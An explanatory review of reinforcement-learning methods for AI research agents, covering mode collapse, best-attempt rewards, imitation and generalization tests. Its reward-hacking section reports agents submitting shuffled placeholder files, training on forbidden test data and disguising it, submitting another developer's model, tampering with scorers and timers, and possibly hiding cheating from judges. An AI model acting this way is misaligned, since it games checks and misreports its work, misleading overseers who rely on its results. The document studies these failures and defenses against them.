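Suppose one kind of idea gains 0.02 nine times in ten, another gains 0.20 one time in twenty, and both gain nothing otherwise. The safe idea gains 0.018 on average and the risky one 0.010, so training on the average reward favors the safe idea. But in 50 tries, the risky idea has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.95^{50}$). Its expected best gain is therefore about 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the safe idea.

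The pretraining reward strongly favors safe ideas. The starting code has a loss of 3.255, which gives a reward of 0.307, and the best idea from the search had a loss of 3.141, which gives 0.318. The best idea therefore raised the reward by only 0.011 compared with changing nothing, while a crash lowers it by 0.307. Even an idea this good would have to run without crashing at least 96.5% as often as a harmless change to get a higher reward on average.

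Better ideas can therefore explain only a small part of the rise from 0.194 to 0.246. If every idea that ran had scored the same as the starting code, the rise would mean that the share of ideas that ran went from 63% to 80%. Some of the rise may also come from avoiding changes that made the network worse. The shorter reasoning fits with more ideas running, because Si and colleagues found that ideas with the longest reasoning ran less often than those with the shortest.

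Common ideas also have an advantage simply because they are common. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the balance between two outcomes changes when training maximizes the average reward:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of proposing idea $i$, and $a_i$ is its advantage, or how far its reward is above the average. If a common idea has a probability of 40% and an advantage of 0.1, the product $p_i a_i$ is 0.04. For a rare idea with a probability of 1% and an advantage of 1.0, the product is only 0.01. The common idea therefore becomes more likely relative to the rare one, even though the rare one is much better.

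Sinha and colleagues describe this process as irreversible. That seems too strong when the less common idea is better, because the common idea's advantage shrinks as it takes over, and with exact updates the better idea would eventually catch up. But training uses samples, and an idea with a probability of one in a thousand is missing from 88% of groups of 128 samples, so training can rarely reinforce it.

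Other groups have seen similar collapses. *REI* (2026), which trains a model to propose improvements to recommender systems, reports that reinforcement learning concentrated the model's proposals on a few families of methods. Changing the loss function, for example, often helps quickly, while a new way of modeling users' interests may need several rounds of work. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes a similar narrowing in automated research loops that edit code, sometimes toward edits that raise the metric without improving the system.

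### Is the executor to blame?

A better executor might also reduce the collapse. If the risky idea in the example worked one time in ten instead of one in twenty, it would be worth 0.020 on average, and ordinary training would favor it over the safe one.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gives models a summary of findings like these and asks them to choose what to work on next. The benchmark's correct answer is to improve the executor, which GPT-OSS 120B chose because the complex ideas were the ones that failed. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change the training objective instead, because over 90% of ideas already ran.

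The 90% figure is misleading here because it comes from Claude models implementing their own pretraining ideas. When GPT-5 wrote the code for Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas, 78% ran in pretraining and 42% in post-training. Si and colleagues found that most code failures involved complicated changes or software that the environment didn't support, so a better executor would probably help. It wouldn't remove the preference for safe ideas, though, because some ambitious ideas fail even with perfect code.

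*Evolving in Thought Space* describes a method that trains only a small model to propose changes, while a larger frozen model writes the code. This provides a strong executor without the compute needed to train a large model.

### Rewarding the best attempt

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* changes the objective to finding one excellent solution to a single problem, so it doesn't matter if most attempts fail. Its method, TTT-Discover, trains a model on that problem alone. It uses the entropic advantage, later adopted by Frontis-MA1, which gives most of the credit to the best attempts.

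A full run makes 50 updates with 512 attempts each, for a total of 25,600. It costs about $500 with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion parameters. Attempts can start from earlier solutions, which the method chooses by the score

$$Q(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

$Q(s)$ is the best reward that any attempt starting from solution $s$ has reached, or the solution's own reward if the method hasn't built on it yet. $P(s)$ is higher for solutions that rank higher, $n(s)$ counts how often the method has built on $s$ or its descendants, $T$ is the total for all solutions, and $c$ sets the weight of exploration. If $T$ = 99 and $c$ = 1, a solution with $Q$ = 0.90, $P$ = 0.10 and $n$ = 9 scores 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00. A solution with $Q$ = 0.70, $P$ = 0.08 and $n$ = 0 scores 0.70 + 0.80 = 1.50, so the method builds on it first.

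The team tested each part of the method on a competition to write the fastest GPU program for one matrix operation. The best human program took 1,371 microseconds.

| Training objective | Builds on earlier solutions | Fastest program, in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Best attempts, with adjusted β | yes | 1,203 |
| Best attempts, with constant β | yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | yes | 1,986 |
| No training | yes | 2,061 |
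| Best attempts, with adjusted β | no | 5,274 |
| Average reward | no | 5,329 |
| No training | no | 5,352 |

When the model could build on earlier solutions, training on the average reward was barely better than no training, while rewarding the best attempts made a large difference. Without earlier solutions, all three approaches did about equally badly. Si and colleagues always started Qwen from the same code, so changing the objective alone might not have helped them much either. The table covers one problem with one result per setup, so the smaller differences may be luck.

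TTT-Discover also set records on two mathematical problems and beat the top human scores in two past programming contests. It fell short of the record on another mathematical problem and did no better than the best human in a second GPU competition.

All of these problems have a continuous score and candidates that take fairly little compute to test. By comparison, 25,600 pretraining experiments, each taking 25 minutes on eight GPUs, would use about 85,000 GPU-hours. TTT-Discover is therefore good evidence that rewarding the best attempt can work, but not that the compute would be manageable for research where each idea needs a training run.

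### Rewarding variety

Even with TTT-Discover, solutions can become too similar. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* tested it with the smaller Qwen3-8B on four mathematical problems, and the variety of its solutions fell to 0.65 bits by epoch 5. That is about the variety there would be if five in six solutions came from one family and the rest from another. The solutions had narrowed this much after only a few hundred attempts, though some narrowing is reasonable once a search has found a promising method.

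The proposed remedy trains five small sets of extra weights, called adapters, on top of the same frozen model. It gives a bonus to attempts where the adapters disagree about what to write next. For $K$ adapters, the disagreement at position $t$ is

$$\mathrm{MI}_t = H(\bar p_t) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_{k,t})$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty, $p_{k,t}$ is adapter $k$'s prediction and $\bar p_t$ is the average prediction. If two adapters are each certain of a different token, the average is an even split, with an uncertainty of one bit. Neither adapter is uncertain by itself, so the disagreement is 1. If both are torn evenly between the same two tokens, it is 0. The bonus is meant to reward ideas that the model hasn't learned to judge, as opposed to places where several continuations are equally good.

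With the bonus, variety stayed at about 1.42 bits, and the best result improved on three of the four problems. The adapters tended to become identical within two or three epochs, so the team added a penalty to keep them different. The runs used 64 attempts per epoch, compared with 512 per update in the original method, so the bonus may matter less in a full-size run.

Si and colleagues tried three simpler remedies on the post-training problem. They added earlier results to the prompt, rewarded longer responses, and penalized ideas that resembled those from the previous epoch. The length reward kept the reasoning from getting shorter but didn't raise the total reward. The penalty kept the ideas varied, and their accuracy rose about as much as in ordinary training. The team stopped these runs early, so the results don't rule out a benefit from longer training.

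Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. In theory, the model then proposes each outcome in proportion to its reward. They tested this method on grid puzzles, tasks with several valid hypotheses, and molecule design, but not on machine-learning research, where it would need a way to decide when two ideas are the same. It would also work poorly with the pretraining reward, because the model would propose the best idea (reward 0.318) only slightly more often than an idea that changes nothing (0.307).

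Ordinary GRPO, which trains on the average reward, can improve the best result when the starting points vary. In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) used it to train two small models on open mathematical problems. For each update, the model writes 16 revisions of each of 32 programs drawn from a database of up to 10,000. A revision that leaves the program unchanged earns −0.3, and the method also penalizes copies of other programs in the database. The trained models beat search without training on all four problems in the main comparison.

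### What does a model keep from one problem?

The useful product of a TTT-Discover run is the solution, and *Learning to Discover at Test Time* treats the trained model as only a means to it. For example, the fastest GPU program also beat the best human programs on three types of GPU that the team hadn't used in training. This shows that the program is useful on other GPUs, but not that the model became better at writing other programs.

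To test whether the model itself had improved, Wang, Su and colleagues took models trained on one problem and ran them without further training. These models progressed faster and reached better scores than the original model, both on the same problem and on others they hadn't trained on. Rewarding only the correct format didn't produce this improvement, and neither did training in a static environment without the growing database. The models therefore seem to have learned something about improving programs. But the new problems were also mathematical optimization tasks in the same harness, which are very different from choosing experiments in machine learning.

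Changing the weights may not be the best way to keep what a model learns on one problem. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) leaves the weights alone and stores written lessons and strategies for later attempts. With Qwen3-8B, this gave slightly better results than TTT-Discover's training on two mathematical problems:

| | Autocorrelation problem (higher is better) | Erdős overlap problem (lower is better) |
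|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9448 | 0.380957 |
| Training only | 0.9472 | 0.380932 |
| Memory only | 0.9492 | 0.380927 |
| Both | 0.9441 | 0.380944 |

Combining written lessons with separately trained weights for each problem gave worse results than either alone. The differences are small, and two problems are too few to show that written lessons are generally better. But the lessons take less storage than the weights, and people can read them.

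### Imitating successful experiments

*ML-AutoResearch* also trains models on the results of experiments, but by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. To check that a generated task runs, GPT-5 attempts it once. If there is an error, GPT-5 either repairs the code using the error log or writes new code from scratch, then tries again. All 555 tasks in the collection passed this check.

The team kept about half of GPT-5's 34,000 attempts at these tasks, selecting complete ones that beat the baseline and fit within the smaller models' context window. Supervised fine-tuning makes each recorded step more likely, given everything that came before it:

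$$\min_\theta\; -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(h_t, a_t \mid \text{history})$$

where $h_t$ is GPT-5's reasoning and $a_t$ its action. The experiment's score determines whether an attempt enters the training data, but it doesn't appear in this formula. A large improvement over the baseline therefore counts no more than a small one. The smaller models also don't get rewards for attempts of their own.

These are the MLGym scores, averaged over three evaluation runs:

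| Qwen3 model | Before training | After training | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.911 ± 0.010 | 0.963 ± 0.024 | 5.7% |
| 8 billion | 0.892 ± 0.037 | 0.973 ± 0.066 | 9.1% |
| 14 billion | 0.929 ± 0.020 | 0.984 ± 0.036 | 5.9% |

The consistency of the gains matters more than the percentages, because the percentages depend on an arbitrary constant in MLGym. Repeating the training with different random seeds gave average gains of 4.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 4.0% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

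The team also replaced GPT-5's attempts with ones by Qwen3-32B, an open model, on the same tasks. This left only about 2,100 attempts after filtering, and the gains fell to 3.0% and 3.2%. The 14-billion model improved in all three evaluation runs, but the 8-billion model improved clearly in only one and got worse in another. So there is little evidence that a weaker teacher is enough, although the smaller amount of data may partly explain the poorer results.

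Imitation seems to have helped mainly with running experiments. The untrained models often made one ineffective edit after another until they ran out of turns. The trained models usually tried something else, and their most common failure was instead a submission in the wrong format. *ML-AutoResearch* names reinforcement learning in the generated environments as the next step. Many of the tasks look suitable, since on 185 of them GPT-5 beat the baseline in some attempts but not others, though smaller models would succeed less often.

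## How do agents earn reward without doing the task?

Agents in these environments have earned reward by handing in placeholder files, training models on forbidden data and altering the software that scores them.

### Weak metrics and placeholder files

In one Kaggle competition, entrants get tweets labeled by sentiment and have to pick out the phrase in each tweet that supports its label. The metric is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words the chosen and correct phrases share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. If the correct phrase is eight words of a ten-word tweet, submitting the whole tweet scores 0.8.

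When Yang and colleagues trained a small model on this competition without partial credit, it learned to write the Jaccard formula into its program and search the test tweets for the best phrase, without using any machine learning. They attribute this to the sparse reward. The model had trouble loading the training data, so the easiest programs to get working were ones that didn't use it. The agent broke no rule, and a hand-written method can be a good competition entry. But the reward was meant to train the model to do machine learning, and this solution gave it no practice in that.

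*Frontis-MA1* reports a simpler case from early experiments, mostly with smaller models. On difficult tasks, the reward soon leveled off at a very low value. In a typical example, the model randomly shuffled the sample submission, a file that only shows the required format, and submitted it. A shuffled file is still valid, so it can earn slightly more than a program that crashes.

### Why shortcuts matter more in training

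When a model takes a shortcut in a test, it makes the measurement unreliable. For example, METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete depends on how one counts the runs in which it cheated. But the test doesn't change the model, and researchers who notice the problem can discard the result.

In training, the model learns from the shortcut. Suppose 15 of 16 programs crash and earn 0, and the last one submits a shuffled sample for a reward of 0.05. GRPO gives that program an advantage of 3.87, the same as it would get for a reward of 1.0, because the advantage doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. The update makes shuffling more common in later groups. Once nearly every program shuffles, the rewards differ only by luck and the model stops learning about the task.

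Training also gives rare shortcuts more chances to appear. If a model tries an exploit once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 7% chance of trying it in one run through MLE-bench's 75 competitions. In a training run of 53,000 attempts, about the length of Faraday's, it would try the exploit about 53 times even if it never became more likely to use it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes a model trained partly on software repair, warns that training can reinforce such behavior and raise scores without improving performance. In its examples, agents looked up the published fix for a bug instead of working one out.

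### Forbidden data and models

PostTrainBench has agents fine-tune small language models and forbids them to train on the test questions or submit a different model. Rank and colleagues used a language model to audit the code and data from a newer batch of agents, and it flagged 23 cases of contamination by five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the benchmark's top scorer, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs.

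Some cases were blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark and repeated them ten times, stating in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Opus 4.6 put test questions into its data-preparation scripts as if they were synthetic examples, and in one case renamed copied functions while keeping their logic and tests. Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's already tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B after its own training attempts failed, and admitted this in a note in the script.

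Other cases are harder to classify. Opus 4.6 looked at which function-calling questions its model got wrong and wrote training data aimed at those failures. A human engineer might do the same with a validation set, but these questions were the final test. Opus 4.6 also used a public dataset that contains problems derived from the coding benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on the function-calling test, apparently by mistake, because the dataset's host labels the test questions "train".

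An agent can also lose track of its instructions during a long attempt. About two and a half hours into one attempt, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with the OpenAI key provided for scoring. Around the seventh hour, after several failed training runs, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its context window by then.

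They also suggest that more capable agents are better at finding exploits, since the best agent had the most flags. That may be true, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second on the benchmark, had no flags.

### Tampering with the timer or the scorer

An agent can also change how the environment measures the result instead of doing the task. In early PostTrainBench runs with simpler instructions, an agent in OpenAI's Codex harness edited the evaluation software to inflate its score. Von Arx, Chan and Barnes of METR reported similar behavior in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), including on RE-Bench. Some RE-Bench tasks reward faster code, and a model can gain by interfering with the timing or scoring instead of speeding up the code. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) summarize METR's finding as models replacing parts of the evaluation software while it was running.

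Some agents tamper with the system the task runs on. *Avalon-M1* reports that agents in its general training environments killed or traced the program that carries out their commands, and moved system libraries. These weren't specifically machine-learning tasks, but research environments also let agents run arbitrary code, so they face the same risk.

### Planting shortcuts on purpose

Cases like these show that agents sometimes cheat, but they don't reliably show how often, because nobody knows how many shortcuts were available. BaitBench, published in August 2026, addresses this by planting one known shortcut in each of three kinds of task. The agent gets a training set and a public test set, writes a prediction program, and can score it on the public set without limit. The designers also keep a hidden test set that doesn't contain the shortcut.

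In the first kind of task, many rows come from the same source, such as one user or device. The value to predict for a row from source $e$ is

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

An agent can learn the first term, which depends on the 50 features $x$. Each source also has a random offset $b_e$, which can't be predicted from the features. Every source appears in both the training and public test sets, so the agent can recover a source's offset by averaging its training values. This fails on the hidden test set, where all the sources are new.

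The second kind has no source labels, but each public test row has near-copies in the training set with the same target value. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so no method can do better than 50% without cheating. The public test labels are in a file the agent can read, although the instructions forbid using them except through the scoring program.

Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents on 180 tasks each. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged the attempts from the code, the logs and the scores on both test sets. Half of the attempts included an extra rule that warned against leakage, duplicates and overlapping sources:

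| Model | Judged as reward hacking, no extra rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All seven | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The overall rate was 57.1%, and the rule lowered it by only 6.2 points, mostly because of GPT-5.4. Kimi's low rate is partly misleading, because more than half of its attempts logged no experiments. Among its attempts that did log experiments, the rate was 46.8%. Asking agents to assess whether each experiment was valid as they logged it barely changed the rate (56.3% with the request, 55.6% without).

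The agents usually knew about the shortcut, but they didn't always question whether it was valid. For six of the seven agents, another judge found signs of awareness in at least 88% of the attempts that both judges had marked as reward hacking. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of these attempts and questioned its validity in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% but still submitted the solutions.

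How much of this is cheating depends on what the agent could reasonably think the task was. Without the extra rule, the agent is told to get the lowest error on the public test set and isn't told that new sources will matter. The sample log lists "try target mean by group", which is close to the shortcut in the first task, as an ordinary experiment. If a shop wants to predict what its existing customers will buy, using each customer's history is the right approach. The 54.0% rate with the rule is therefore better evidence that agents disregard validity than the 60.2% rate without it.

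Specific bans may work better than a general warning. In a small preliminary trial, Prasad and colleagues removed four rules from PostTrainBench's instructions, including the bans on test data and on other models, and agents cheated in four of five runs. The researchers found no cheating in four runs with the rules in place. The runs had different time limits and base models, so this evidence is only suggestive. The contamination that Rank and colleagues found also occurred with the bans in force.

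### When honest work overstates a result

An agent can follow every rule and still report a score that is too high. Suppose it trains 100 models that are all equally good, and measures each on validation data with a random error of 0.01. It then keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 100 normally distributed errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_{100})\right] \approx 2.51 \times 0.01 \approx 0.025$$

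The winner therefore looks about 0.025 better than it is. With ten models the overestimate would be about 0.015, and with 1,000 about 0.032. A random error of 0.01 is realistic, since measuring an accuracy of 90% on 900 examples gives an error of that size. If all the models use the same validation examples, they share some of the error, so the winner gains less from luck.

Choosing by validation score still helps when the models differ in quality. If their true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 0.01, the winner scores about 0.035 higher on validation than the average model, and half of that gap is a true difference in quality.

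*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tests several search methods on MLE-bench Lite. The agents' medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if they had submitted the solution with the best test score instead of the one with the best validation score. No real selection method could close this whole gap, because the best test score is partly due to luck. In *AIRA_2* (Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2026), the harness controls the data split and hides the validation labels from the agent. With this setup, results kept improving over longer searches, and *AIRA_2* attributes the overfitting in earlier work to noisy evaluation rather than to agents memorizing the data.

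The distinction between overfitting and reward hacking isn't always clear in BaitBench either. Its smallest coin-flip tasks have only 20 public test rows. An agent that tried 100 random predictors and kept the best would score about 77% on those rows without looking at the labels. With 20,000 rows, the same search would reach only about 51%. The judges are told to count a large gap between public and hidden scores as reward hacking even if it results from ordinary optimization, so some of the flagged attempts may be overfitting. These can't account for much of the overall rate, though, because the coin-flip tasks had a rate of 16.3%, while the other two kinds of task had rates of 82.5% and 72.5%.

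The remedies differ too. More validation data or fewer comparisons reduce honest overfitting, but they wouldn't stop an agent from averaging values by source, which works equally well on large and small public test sets.

### Can an agent game a rubric?

Falck and colleagues suggest that judging a complete attempt afterward may allow less reward hacking than a fixed grader does. A developer has to specify a grader in advance, which gives the agent a fixed target, whereas a judge can respond to whatever the agent did, so they call it a moving target. As support, they note that Faraday often ran the real experiment where other agents produced only something that looked like one. They say it is not yet known whether this approach reduces reward hacking at scale.

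The target changes less than this suggests, because Faraday made more than 200 attempts at each training figure against the same hidden rubric, and the rewards carry information about its contents. The examples of Faraday's rigor are the cases where the judge favored it most, and it only matched Claude on scientific integrity overall.

In the research-plan experiment by Goel and colleagues, the judge also graded finished work against a hidden rubric, yet it came to reward needless detail. That judge was weaker than Replica's and had no code to inspect. Being able to inspect and rerun code may therefore protect against gaming more than judging work after it is finished does.

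A team could test Falck and colleagues' claim directly by training two copies of the same model on the same experiments, one with a fixed grader and one with a judge, and planting an optional shortcut in every task. People who didn't know which copy produced each attempt would then check random samples from several points in training. If the claim is right, use of the shortcut should grow more slowly in the copy trained with the judge.

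Ten of their own extra tasks could provide an easier test of whether the judge rewards good experiments or agreement with the text. For each of these tasks, a language model rewrote a paper to change its claim, usually to the opposite. One rewritten paper claims that a correction step in Adam, a common training method, is unnecessary, although the original found that training can become unstable without it. An honest replication should often contradict such a paper, so the test would be to check whether the high-scoring attempts did.

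### What each defense costs

Hidden test data is the most common defense. The *Frontis-MA1* harness, for instance, hides test data and also removes the official score from the program output that the model sees when it revises a solution. These measures leave the agent with less data to learn from and less feedback. Hiding the labels isn't enough if the hidden data contains the same shortcut. In BaitBench's first task, the shortcut would raise the score on a hidden test set with the same sources as the training set, just as it does on the public one. The designer has to anticipate the problem and reserve whole sources for the hidden test set. If training uses the hidden score as its reward, measuring real progress requires another test set that is never used in training.

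An isolated grader runs where the agent can't change it. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains agents on software and other tasks, restores protected test files before scoring and deletes old versions of the code that contain the solution. This prevents tampering without relying on a judge, but it takes engineering work for each type of environment. Strict isolation can also make research tasks less realistic. Cutting off the internet stops an agent from downloading a finished solution, but also from reading papers or finding datasets.

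Safeguards can distort training by blocking honest work. *Avalon-M1* reports that some safeguards did this, and warns that the model treats a false zero from the environment as a real result. These errors don't average out, because they tend to follow particular behavior. For example, if a network filter blocked downloads of pretrained models, every program that relied on one would fail, and the agent would learn to avoid a good method.

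A judge can catch some cheating before any code runs. *Frontis-MA1* uses o3-mini to read each program and gives flagged programs a reward of −0.5 without running them. This saves computing time but requires up to 256 judgments per training round. *Frontis-MA1* doesn't report the judge's error rate. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of 256 programs, two or three honest ones would get a lower reward than a program that crashes. The judge also can't detect some cheating from the code alone. For example, a program that predicts from the most similar training rows looks normal, and only the data shows that those rows are copies of the test rows.

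How well a penalty works depends on how often the judge catches the cheating. If an undetected shortcut earns $r$ and a detected one earns −0.5, the shortcut does worse on average than a crash, which earns 0, only if the chance of detection $c$ satisfies

$$c > \frac{r}{r + 0.5}$$

To remove the incentive to cheat, the judge has to catch more than 9% of cases for a shuffled sample worth 0.05, and more than two thirds for a shortcut worth the full reward of 1.0. PostTrainBench's penalty is milder because a flagged run gets the base model's score. That is reasonable for a test, but in training, an agent whose own attempts had failed, like Kimi K2.5, would have nothing to lose by cheating.

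Harsher penalties lower the required detection rate but make false alarms more damaging. They also give models a reason to hide cheating, because a cheating program that looks honest to the judge escapes the penalty. Opus 4.6's renamed functions suggest that models may hide cheating even without such penalties in training. To find out whether a model is learning to fool the judge, developers can have people or a different judge inspect a random sample of the attempts that passed. They have to keep those verdicts out of the reward, or the model could learn to fool the second check as well.

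## Do the gains carry over to tasks outside the training set?

Training on competitions or old papers is useful mainly if the agent also gets better at work that nobody has turned into an environment. Tests of such improvement range from new competitions in an unfamiliar harness to papers from other sciences. Most show some gain, but those furthest from the training tasks provide the weakest evidence.

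### New competitions and unfamiliar harnesses

The SandMLE models practiced on small invented tasks in the ReAct harness. Zhou and colleagues then tested them on 62 real Kaggle competitions from MLE-Dojo. They used two harnesses that had played no part in training: AIDE, and MLE-Dojo's own MLE-Agent with a limit of 15 steps. The human-rank score is roughly the percentage of human entrants that the agent beats:

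| Qwen3 model and harness | Valid submissions, untrained | Valid submissions, SandMLE | Human rank, untrained | Human rank, demonstrations only | Human rank, SandMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, MLE-Agent | 17 of 62 | 25 | 9.62 | 0.65 | 12.55 |
| 14 billion, AIDE | 46 | 47 | 37.73 | 27.51 | 37.86 |
| 30 billion, MLE-Agent | 44 | 52 | 29.12 | 7.34 | 38.56 |
| 30 billion, AIDE | 37 | 48 | 25.99 | 28.14 | 28.72 |

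The paper's summary reports a gain of up to 32.4%. The 30-billion-parameter model achieved this with MLE-Agent, rising from 29.12 to 38.56. With AIDE, the same model gained 10.5%, and the 14-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing.

Much of the improvement comes from making more valid submissions. If an invalid submission counts as zero, the 30-billion model with MLE-Agent averaged 41 on its valid submissions before training and 46 after. At the old average, the eight extra valid submissions alone would have raised its overall score to about 34, accounting for a little over half of the gain. In the other three rows, the average per valid submission fell. The extra submissions probably came from harder competitions, so the solutions didn't necessarily get worse, but these rows show little sign of better modeling.

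On the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, the models also won more medals in AIRA, another harness they hadn't trained in. The 14-billion-parameter model went from two medals to five, and the 30-billion-parameter model went from four to six. These gains are larger than those with AIDE.

The models trained only to imitate demonstrations did much worse outside their usual harness. This fine-tuning helped the 30-billion-parameter model in ReAct, but in MLE-Agent it cut the number of valid submissions from 44 to 11. Training can make a model worse in a harness it wasn't trained in. Imitation probably doesn't always have this effect, because Du and colleagues, who used much more varied demonstrations, got most of their gain from imitation and kept most of it in Claude Code.

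Frontis-MA1's results on MLE-bench Lite are better evidence of improved modeling, although the harness used the same four operations as its training. Its base model failed to produce a valid submission in only seven of 66 attempts, so at least half of the 14 medals that training added must have come from better solutions. *Frontis-MA1* reports that the extra medals covered all five types of data in the benchmark: four each for text and audio, three for mixed data, two for images and one for tables.

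### Other research tasks

The models in *ML-AutoResearch* learned from GPT-5's attempts at generated tasks in MLGym's format. The team also tested them on MLAgentBench, an older set of machine-learning experiments with different code and scoring programs. These are normalized scores on five tasks, averaged over three evaluation runs:

| Qwen3 model | Untrained | Trained | Gain | Gain in standard errors |
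|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.101 ± 0.100 | 0.101 | 1.7 |
| 8 billion | 0.044 ± 0.077 | 0.215 ± 0.212 | 0.171 | 1.3 |
| 14 billion | 0.126 ± 0.127 | 0.420 ± 0.193 | 0.294 | 2.2 |

All three models improved, but only the largest gain is clearly bigger than the variation between runs. The spread of the 4-billion-parameter model's scores implies that its whole gain comes from two successful attempts out of 15.

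The detailed MLGym results suggest that, as with SandMLE, the models improved most consistently at getting experiments to work at all. In 39 attempts at the 13 tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model's valid solutions rose from 21 to 38 and the 14-billion model's from 29 to 38. But on the eight tasks where the 14-billion model produced a valid solution every time both before and after training, its average score improved on five and got worse on three, including the video game Breakout, where it fell from 48.1 to 39.8. The 4-billion model's accuracy on a language-inference task dropped from 83% to 54%.

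AutoResearch is structured differently from MLGym. The agent gets the training script of a small language model and has to find settings that lower the model's error in predicting text, measured in bits per byte. The trained models did about 5% better than the baselines, which shows that the benefit isn't confined to MLGym's format. *ML-AutoResearch* stresses that they proposed better settings on the first attempt. A first attempt can't draw on earlier results, so the gain may reflect better guesses about settings more than a better ability to learn from experiments.

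The team also checked whether the training tasks resembled the test tasks. No training description shared a run of eight words with any task in MLGym or MLAgentBench. They then used a language model to convert each description into a vector and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. Only six of the 555 training tasks scored above 0.60 against any test task, and none above 0.70. All six resembled MLGym tasks, and they supplied less than 0.9% of the training data. This makes it unlikely that the models had practiced the test tasks during training. But the check covers only names and descriptions, so it could miss similar code, and *ML-AutoResearch* acknowledges that familiarity with MLGym's format may account for some of the gain there.

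### Published scientific results

NatureBench asks agents to match or beat results from papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. It has 90 tasks in six scientific fields and hides both the test answers and the paper's method. For each task, it measures the relative gap between the agent's result $m$ and the published one:

$$g = d\,\frac{m - m_{\text{published}}}{|m_{\text{published}}|}$$

Here $d$ is 1 if higher scores are better and −1 if lower scores are better. An agent matches the paper if $g$ is at least 0 and surpasses it if $g$ is above 0.1. If the published error is 0.50 and the agent reduces it to 0.44, $g$ is 0.12, so the agent surpasses the paper.

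The Frontis-MA1 team used a subset of ten tasks, with four hours of search for each and no web search:

| Model | Harness | Matched | Surpassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, before training | AIRA-Evo | 2 of 10 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, before training | OpenMLE-Evo | 5 | 2 |
| Frontis-MA1 | OpenMLE-Evo | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 10 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 10 | 7 |

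Training added two matches, while changing only the harness had added three. Two extra matches are very weak evidence that training helped. At best, Frontis-MA1 matched the same five papers as its base model and two more. If training had made no difference, each of those two tasks would have been equally likely to favor either model, and both would favor Frontis-MA1 one time in four. If each model succeeded on some tasks where the other failed, the evidence is weaker still. *Frontis-MA1* reports a single result for each setup and notes that one task is worth ten percentage points.

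The tasks are also more like Frontis-MA1's training tasks than their scientific subjects suggest. Eight of the ten are classification or regression, as are most of the training tasks. One task is to predict how mutations affect proteins, using 11 sets of measurements. Frontis-MA1 reached a $g$ of 0.116, compared with 0.024 for its base model. Its final step added features based on where each mutation occurs and averaged several gradient-boosting models, a normal approach in a Kaggle competition. The result is still useful because a lot of scientific work involves prediction problems like this one, but it doesn't show that the model learned to choose a scientific question or design an experiment.

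### Other sciences, altered papers and larger budgets

Faraday's test covers many more tasks. It uses 68 figures from papers in other sciences, which Falck and colleagues kept out of Faraday's training. Faraday came first on 60% of these, compared with 73% of the figures it had trained on. Its scores were on average 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. With this many tasks, the lead is unlikely to be luck.

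Faraday's behavior on the held-out papers looks much like its behavior on the training papers. One held-out figure shows a search for molecules with good properties in a space learned by a neural network. Like the paper's network, Faraday's could turn any point in that space back into a molecule. GPT-5.5 used a simplified version that couldn't, so it took every molecule in its figure from the dataset. For a paper on materials, Faraday repeated each experiment five times and reported the spread, while GPT-5.5 ran each one once. Both examples have unusually large differences in score, and the behavior that carried over could include habits that the judge overrates.

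Falck and colleagues next tested Faraday on altered versions of ten papers, five from the training set and five from the test set. For each paper, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one version with a changed claim, like the altered Adam paper, and one with the same claim about a different dataset. In one case, a figure about images of handwritten digits became one about images of clothing. The judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 tasks.

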